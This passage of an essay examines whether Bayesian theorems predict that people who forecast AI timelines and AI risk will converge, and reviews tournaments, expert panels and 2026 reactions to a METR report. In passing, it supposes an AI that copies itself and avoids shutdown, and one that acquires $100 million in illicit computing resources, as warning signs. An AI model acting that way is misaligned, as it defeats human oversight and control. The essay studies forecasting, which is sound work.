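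### The event happens only once

At the start, however, Ana thinks transformative AI will probably arrive within ten years and settle the dispute. She gives only a 25 per cent chance to ten years passing without its arrival, while Ben gives it 68 per cent.

If transformative AI arrives in the third year, Ana and Ben agree about the date, because it has happened. They still disagree about whether the world was fast, to which Ana now gives a probability of 0.96 and Ben 0.62. They can't learn which of them had the better model by watching more arrivals, as they could by flipping a coin again, because transformative AI arrives only once.

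The example also makes agreement easier by giving each year the same chance of arrival, so that every year is informative. Many people's timelines instead concentrate probability in a particular period. Suppose Ana gives 90 per cent to arrival between 2032 and 2036 and 10 per cent to the 2050s, while Ben does the reverse, and both spread their probability evenly within each period. Both rule out arrival before 2032, so its absence until then favours neither view, and the distance between their timelines stays at 0.80 until the end of 2031. Three more years without arrival reduce it only to 0.74. If arrival still hasn't happened by the end of 2036, the distance drops to zero, because both then spread all their probability evenly over the 2050s.

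So the theorem can hold and still be of little practical use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, points out that if very capable AI comes in the late 2020s, governments and companies may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence has settled what experts disagree about. To agree sooner, Ana and Ben would need to learn from something other than the arrival of such AI.

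### The same result, read two ways

If people share a prior, conversation should remove any disagreement that comes from private information, as in Aumann's theorem. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the conversation need not be unreasonably long. But Sarma and colleagues report wide disagreement about timelines even among people who have similar training, work for the same organization and see the same data. This suggests that they have different priors or interpret the data differently.

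Shared evidence can drive people apart when they disagree about what it means. Suppose Ana gives a probability of 0.7 that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and Ben gives 0.1. An AI system then passes a hard new test of research skill. Ana thought a pass had a probability of 0.8 if transformative AI would arrive in that time and 0.2 if it would not, so her likelihood ratio is 4. Ben expects companies to train their systems for such tests in any case, so he put the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.75, a ratio of 1.2. After updating on the pass, Ana's probability rises to about 0.90 and Ben's to about 0.12.

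Ana's odds rise from 7/3 to 28/3, a probability of 0.90. Ben's rise from 1/9 to 2/15, a probability of 0.12. Both have moved towards "near", but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 0.60 to about 0.79.

Before the test, Ben gave a pass a probability of 0.77, while Ana, who has the shorter timeline, gave it only 0.62. A failure would have left them closer together, lowering Ana's forecast to 0.37 and Ben's to 0.04, but both thought it less likely than a pass. Averaging over both results, Ana expected the test to leave a gap of 0.61 between their forecasts and Ben expected 0.68, so neither could have recommended it as a way to end their disagreement.

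Would more tests help? If Ben judged each test separately, with a ratio of 1.2 every time, twelve passes would bring him to about even odds, and he would eventually join Ana. His doubt may be about such tests in general, though. Say he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that companies can train for any test of this kind, in which case systems pass 90 per cent of the time whether or not transformative AI is near. Otherwise, they pass 90 per cent of the time if it is near and 30 per cent if it is not. His likelihood ratio after n passes in a row is then

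1 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1/3)ⁿ).

This is 1.2 after the first pass, as before, but it can never exceed 4/3. However many tests the systems pass, Ben's probability stays below 13 per cent, while Ana's approaches certainty. The doubt applies to every test at once, like the doubt about paid reviews in the hotel example, so more results do not remove it.

The published dispute looks much like this. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), authors from both camps say they expect AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are meant to represent, so high scores don't show that the work will be easy to automate. The *AI 2027* authors grant that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, and they treat some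 benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

If that is right, forecasts of next year's observations already differ so little that a merging theorem about them would add almost nothing. Vovk's betting test would not help either, because Sceptic makes money only where two forecasts differ.

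In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow change because they expect organizations, laws and habits to adapt slowly even if capabilities advance fast. So they say that nobody should become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing new model, or more sceptical of it after a breakthrough "announced tomorrow", which is close to giving such news a likelihood ratio of 1. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that today's reasons for expecting slow change no longer matter.

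Data on adoption have not distinguished between the views any better. Sarma and colleagues note that people have taken up AI products unusually fast, which suggests low barriers to adoption, while studies up to 2025 found little effect on the wider economy. The small effect could mean that AI will spread slowly, or it could reflect the usual delay before a new technology brings economic benefits, as happened with electricity.

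Research automation is a more promising signal, because the camps at least agree on its direction. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people doing the work. The strength of the signal remains open because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, more automation might be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, rather than being a sign that progress is about to speed up.

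### An argument that the priors will never wash out

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this sort of reasoning to the risk of AI catastrophe rather than to dates. Its example involves two ideal Bayesians who describe the world differently. One thinks of advanced AI as risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The other thinks of it as an approaching asteroid, an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone.

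According to the post, both models predict the history of AI so far equally well, so another year without catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leaves the priors where they were. Other events may move the two people's estimates in opposite directions. If a new AI system finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software, one person concludes that capabilities are advancing faster than control and raises their estimate of the risk, while the other expects the warning to make governments act and lowers theirs. The post cites Nielsen and Stewart's result on polarization for the extreme case in which each person assigns zero probability to the other's mechanism.

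The first argument is weaker for timelines than for risk. A quiet year may provide no evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous, but in the example of the fast and slow worlds, it cut the odds of a fast world by nearly a fifth.

Even for risk, the argument assumes a lot. Each model has implications for algorithms, companies and governments, and people can test many of these without waiting for a catastrophe. The post answers that such evidence helps only if it favours one model over the other, and that two well-developed models will both fit whatever has happened. But a model loose enough to fit any record afterwards had to spread its probability over all of them beforehand, so it gave the actual record less probability than a rival that predicted it sharply.

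The post also treats the gap between the two people, measured in log odds, as a random walk, with some observations widening it and others narrowing it. Bayes' rule alone does not produce such a walk. The convergence result behind the Blackwell–Dubins proof implies that a Bayesian is certain in advance that their own probability for any event will eventually converge. Two people who meet the theorem's condition therefore can't expect to keep taking steps of a fixed size in log odds forever, unless at least one of them is approaching certainty. The random walk could still describe a few decades of argument, which may be all that matters in practice.

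### When nobody can say whether it has happened

The case for convergence assumed that Ana and Ben could check whether transformative AI had arrived. The usual comparison with the industrial revolution makes this difficult. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often use a more measurable standard instead, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. If AI raised world economic growth from 3 to 12 per cent a year, Ana could say that transformative AI had arrived, because the change was as big as the industrial revolution, while Ben could say that it had not, because growth was only four times as fast.

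Two forecasters may agree about every statistic, past and future, and still disagree about whether transformative AI has arrived. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply, because "transformative AI has arrived" is no longer an event in the sequence of observations. Which mint made the coin is also not an event in the sequence, but that question has an answer, and this one may not. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar claim in their guide about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. They argue that we won't necessarily know whether anyone has built it, even afterwards.

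Definitions can shift forecasts by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is forecasting when a capability will first exist and the other when it will change the economy.

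A clearly defined question can also be impossible to settle, however long we wait. The LessWrong post gives the example of a "permanent loss of humanity's potential". No finite record can establish that a loss is permanent, since recovery might come later. But if people could say exactly what counts as recovery, the merging theorem would still bring Ana's and Ben's probabilities together, as it does for the claim that all ravens are black. Vagueness is a more serious problem, because it leaves them without a common event to assign a probability to.

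Prediction platforms deal with vagueness by writing resolution criteria, the exact rules that decide how a question will be settled. Sarma and colleagues observe that checkable criteria are narrower than what most people mean by AGI and easier to meet, so the resulting forecasts are probably too early for the broader idea. Ana and Ben can expect their opinions to merge on the narrow question. But when a system meets the criteria, they may still disagree about whether this brings a transformed economy any closer, making it one more piece of evidence that they interpret differently.

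### A process that keeps changing

Many results about learning a hidden state, including those of Savage and of Acemoglu and colleagues, assume that the signals are exchangeable once the state is fixed. A person regards signals as exchangeable if the probability they assign to a record depends only on how often each signal appears, not on the order. For an infinite sequence, Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that this is equivalent to treating the signals as independent draws from one unknown distribution.

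Treating signals as exchangeable is a fair approximation for hotel reviews but a bad one for AI progress. Suppose AI systems take a test once a year, fail it three times and then pass it three times. Someone who treats the results as exchangeable and started with a uniform prior over the pass rate gives a pass on the next test a probability of (3 + 1)/(6 + 2), or one half. They would give the same answer if the three passes had come first. Anyone who follows AI would find the first record much more encouraging. As Acemoglu and colleagues note, people who treat signals as exchangeable don't expect patterns over time to continue, and in AI such patterns are a large part of the evidence.

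The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still holds, because it doesn't require exchangeability. But Ana and Ben can no longer infer the state from the data in the usual way, which relies on long-run frequencies. If a process keeps changing, its frequencies may never settle, or they may provide little information about the present. Kurz's two forecasters, who agreed about every long-run frequency but disagreed year after year, faced a process of this kind.

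Ana and Ben can partly fix this by treating growth rates, rather than levels, as exchangeable. If the length of task that AI systems can complete grows by a similar factor each year, they can both learn that factor and agree about next year. But they can't learn in the same way whether the trend will continue at lengths no system has reached. Ana may expect it to continue until AI does whole research projects, while Ben may expect it to slow at tasks that take people months. Both views fit every observation from shorter tasks. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

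The tests used to measure AI progress also change. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that systems score close to the maximum and the test stops being informative. Researchers then write a harder one. Ana and Ben therefore see many short series of scores instead of one long one, and they have to judge how each new test relates to transformative AI.

### Making the signals shared

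Ana and Ben could write down their likelihoods before the results come in. For the research test, Ana would record 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben would record 0.9 and 0.75. This would stop either of them from deciding afterwards that a surprising result had been unimportant all along. They would also see that they differ most over how often AI systems would pass such tests if transformative AI were far off. They could look for evidence on that, for instance by checking how often systems passed earlier tests without much effect on the work those tests were supposed to represent.

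If this led them to agree on a likelihood ratio as low as 2 for each new result, and the results were independent given the state, ten favourable results would raise Ana's probability to 99.96 per cent and Ben's to 99.1 per cent, so their different priors would hardly matter.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recommends something similar for the debate about risk. Rival camps should agree beforehand on an event that must precede a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources, and on which way it should move their estimates. This is good advice, but they also need to agree roughly on the size of the update. Ana and Ben both moved towards "near" when the system passed the test, and the gap between them still grew.

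Some proposals for such events already exist. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who assume longer timelines should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second is hard to use as a shared signal at present because AI companies hold the best data on it. The review therefore recommends that the companies develop standard measures they could share with others.

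Even public facts are not always shared in the sense the theorems require. Narayanan and Kapoor remark in their guide that the two camps disagree about things they can already observe, such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy. Blackwell and Dubins assumed that both people record the same signals, so the camps have to agree on how to measure the present before they can agree on what it implies.

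Agreed resolution criteria would help most if they covered the stages separately. Ana and Ben could set one test for when a capability first exists, another for when businesses use it widely, and a third for when its effects show up in national statistics. They might find that they agree about the first and differ only about the delays that follow. The first two stages would also give them something to observe years before the third.

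The choice of signal matters too, since a result that both camps expect can't help show which is right. The Asterisk article ends with a call for measures that would distinguish the two futures early. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems on real tasks outside the usual benchmarks. In their first experiment, an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, making two errors, one of which a person had to fix. Tests like this bear on how far benchmark scores carry over to real work, the point that divides the camps. But for a result to narrow the gap, each camp would have to say beforehand how likely it thought success was if transformative AI were near, and how likely if it were not.

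## Have AI forecasters converged as the evidence came in?

Several studies have recorded the views of people who disagree about AI before and after a period of argument or news. The most careful of these studies are mainly about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, while most of the evidence from 2026 is about when transformative AI will arrive. People can agree on the date and still disagree about the danger, so agreement on one question is weak evidence of agreement on the other.

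### Four months of paid argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. From June to October they made forecasts, explained them to one another and revised them. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasion.

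The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this "would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents" weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, on questions that would not be resolved soon enough for them to be embarrassed by a wrong answer.

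The theorems don't imply that ideal Bayesians would have converged here. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees agreement only after unlimited shared evidence, and four months in 2022 produced very little evidence about 2100. Aumann's theorem covers conversation, but only between people who start from the same prior, and nothing suggests that these participants did. An ideal Bayesian also already knows everything that follows logically from their own beliefs, so an argument that contains no new facts can't move them. Ordinary people can learn from an argument they hadn't thought of, so in that respect a lack of movement is more surprising in them.

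We would still expect some movement, because the experts presumably knew facts that the superforecasters did not, and the tournament gave them a reason to share those facts. But the result is at least as much evidence against a shared prior, or against trust between the groups, as it is against Bayesian updating.

Karger and colleagues support their explanation with two further findings. The first is that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the most and least worried forecasters agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. A difference in how people interpret evidence would produce the same pattern, just as the two readers of hotel reviews predicted every review alike but disagreed about the hotel. It is harder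 for such a difference to explain the second finding, that the worried forecasters overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk, because months of discussion ought to have corrected that mistake.

The tournament was also an imperfect test of persuasion. According to the same discussion, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so comparing the experts at the start and at the end partly compares different groups of people. Participants complained that they had to argue in slow comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten.

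### Looking for the question that would settle it

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more contact. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) describes the study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven were concerned, and had come to the project through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

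According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned median fell. In odds, the concerned median went from about 330 times the sceptical one to about 210 times. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

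Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also mostly expected similar things to happen by 2030. The participants proposed "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the strongest was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said a real demonstration would worry them more, and the concerned group would worry less if years went by without one.

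Even so, the institute expected one of the best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair. It remarks that if a single question could close much more of the gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already, but this is not true in general. One question could end a large disagreement if Ana were sure that the answer would be yes, Ben were sure that it would be no, and both were willing to revise their forecasts to fit the answer.

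A Bayesian's expected posterior equals their prior, so if Ana and Ben agree on how likely each answer to a question is, neither can expect the answer to bring them closer on average. Suppose Ana puts the risk at 20 per cent and Ben at 0.12 per cent, and both think a yes and a no equally likely. A yes would move Ana to 30 per cent and Ben to 0.20 per cent, and a no would move them to 10 and 0.04 per cent. The gap would then be 29.80 or 9.96 points, which averages 19.88, the same as it is now. A good crux therefore has to be a question on which the two sides make different predictions, and the collaboration found few of those.

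Much of the disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90 per cent and the concerned group's was 88 per cent. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as causing a major fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance.

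The institute traces some of this to starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. More conversation won't remove differences in priors like these. The groups also disagreed about which questions were important. The concerned group was interested mainly in research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and the sceptics in lethal technologies and signs of AI seeking power. An answer that mattered a lot to one side therefore often mattered little to the other.

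Such stubbornness is common in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### When the first answers arrived

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate on these. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

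Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
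| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong in every row. If we treat the two columns as rival forecasts and assume the four outcomes were independent, the likelihood ratio is about 65 in the experts' favour. But the same general improvement in AI raised all four outcomes, so they are far from independent and the real ratio is much smaller.

The experts did not have this advantage on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

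So the overall scores can't settle the dispute about the long run. If two groups gave similar probabilities to what happened, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and the record barely changes an onlooker's opinion of them. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that hardly changed, and these could not have separated the groups, whichever was right about 2100.

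Even if one side had clearly forecast better, that would not have settled the dispute over long-term risk, since someone can predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about whether high scores lead to catastrophe. The institute found correlations close to zero between individual participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the groups differ on some of them. The superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave a 9 per cent chance. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, so the answer both groups expected would give an onlooker almost no help in judging between them.

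### Progress beat the forecasts again

The news since then has mostly pointed towards shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

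The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had forecast a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, which was higher than most forecasts. The score reached 94 per cent by September.

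Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the AI score was 20 points higher than forecast. People who had just seen a jump in scores could evidently predict a year ahead fairly well, and most of Todd's worst examples come from 2026.

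AI has also had no large effect on employment or economic growth so far, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. This favours people with long timelines only slightly, because many people with short timelines expected it too.

When AI progress is faster than everyone expected, everyone's timeline should shorten, but this shared shift need not narrow the gap between two people. Suppose Ben gives transformative AI by 2035 a probability of 5 per cent and Ana gives it 50. Several independent results then come in, and both agree that each has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of arrival by 2035.

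| Results so far | Ben | Ana | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

Ana and Ben interpret every result the same way and are on course to agree, yet after two results they are further apart than when they began. So a gap that widened in 2026 does not prove that the two camps interpret evidence differently. If the gap then narrows, that may simply be because both sides are approaching certainty.

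### A panel that answered the same question twice

Researchers need to ask the same people the same question more than once to tell whether their forecasts have moved closer together or just shifted in the same direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the best attempt so far, a monthly survey that launched publicly in November 2025 with 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public.

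In the panel's first wave, in the summer of 2025, respondents predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The eighth wave repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average answers from the two waves. Its averages for experts and superforecasters include only the 264 people who answered both times.

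| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three averages rose over these nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', so the two groups converged, and the gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average barely moved, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81 and its gap with the superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

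That is the clearest sign of convergence in any of these data, but it is modest. Group averages can meet while the individuals in each group stay as far apart as before, and the institute does not report whether the spread between individuals narrowed. About 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 per cent rose by more than a point, and 11 per cent fell by more than a point, against the general trend. Some of those falls are probably noise, since few people could reproduce their own answer to such a question after nine months.

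Forecasters also came to agree more about which level was most likely. The share of experts who thought it was level 8 rose from 38 to 53 per cent. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026. The two groups' average probabilities for each of levels 8, 9 and 10 now differ by less than three percentage points.

The scale measures importance by 2040, which is only indirectly about timelines. The eighth wave also asked for a date for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave a median probability of 80 per cent that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling by 2039 and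 another quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament, and their median dates are now three years apart. We can't tell whether the medians have moved closer, because the panel had not asked this question before. The tournament's gap isn't a comparable baseline, since it concerned the risk of extinction and the tournament had different members. The experts also differ widely among themselves, with 26 years between their quartiles, far more than the gap between the two groups.

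On one narrower question, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The median superforecaster expected an AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were much closer, with medians between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

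In its ninth wave, the panel turned to risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. It contrasts these figures with a 25 per cent estimate for human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Experts' timelines can therefore shorten along with everyone else's while their risk estimates are still a small fraction of the most worried people's.

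### One report and several readings of it

The panel's figures on dates stop in May 2026, and individuals have made the biggest revisions since then. Many of these came after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that historical rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

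The *AI 2027* team had already been revising its forecasts. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the team's timelines had shortened only slightly further (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

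A much larger change followed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which had a probability of less than 4 per cent under even the team's most aggressive model. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 per cent chance to a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. Opinions within this camp had drawn together by 10 November, when every author thought that one would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

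Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, read the same report and was not persuaded. Tadepalli first published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with them on reflection. One objection is that the report is evidence about automating AI research, but people with long timelines usually dispute the next step, from automated research to AI that is better than people at everything. They expect the lack of data from outside AI research, for example, to delay that step.

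Suppose Ana and Ben both read the report and raise their probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 0.2 to 0.6. Ana thinks there is a 0.8 probability that such a system would lead to superintelligence by the end of that year, and Ben thinks it is 0.2. Ana's probability of superintelligence in 2027 rises from 0.16 to 0.48, and Ben's rises from 0.04 to 0.12. They agree completely about what the report shows, but the gap between their probabilities of superintelligence has tripled, from 0.12 to 0.36.

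A single reader can divide the question in the same way. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate until it produced superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow that progress.

Tadepalli also disputes the size of the effect. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the best AI rather than an older model, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic had also increased its computing power for experiments faster than usual, which would explain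 part of the acceleration.

More data could resolve some of this, but the data are not fully shared. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most readers therefore saw the conclusion but not all the evidence, and had to decide how much to trust the people who had seen the rest.

Some people who had stressed the limits of current AI moved towards shorter timelines. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term" because AI systems could not learn on the job as people do. A year later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expected superintelligence by 2030 but still thought the missing abilities were holding AI back. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a survey of reactions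 to the report, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also has a short timeline. Kanchwala reported in October 2026, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

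*Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reports that his earlier range was three to five years. Part of that change may simply reflect the passage of time. Someone who said "three to five years" in October 2025 and never changed their mind would say "two to four" in October 2026. The forecasters' estimates are also hard to compare because Hassabis's AGI, a superhuman AI researcher and the panel's AGI are different milestones.

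So the named forecasters mostly moved in the same direction, but their published estimates don't show whether they moved closer together. Nobody has asked the leading authors on both sides the same question over time, and those who publish a revision are probably the ones whose views have changed most. Someone whose forecast stays at 2045 all year has little reason to write about it.

The way people revised their forecasts also shows that they are not ideal Bayesians. Mowshowitz complains that many of the November updates looked like people catching up on evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes larger swings, from excitement about short timelines in early 2025 to scepticism later that year, then suddenly back to short timelines in early 2026. It argues that AI itself improved "gradually but relentlessly"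 over the same years. If moods spread in this way, forecasters can come to agree without learning anything from a shared signal, and can disagree again when the mood changes.

METR's next set of results included something each camp had expected. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but models remained weaker where the work required judgement. For example, METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that the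 models fell short on them.
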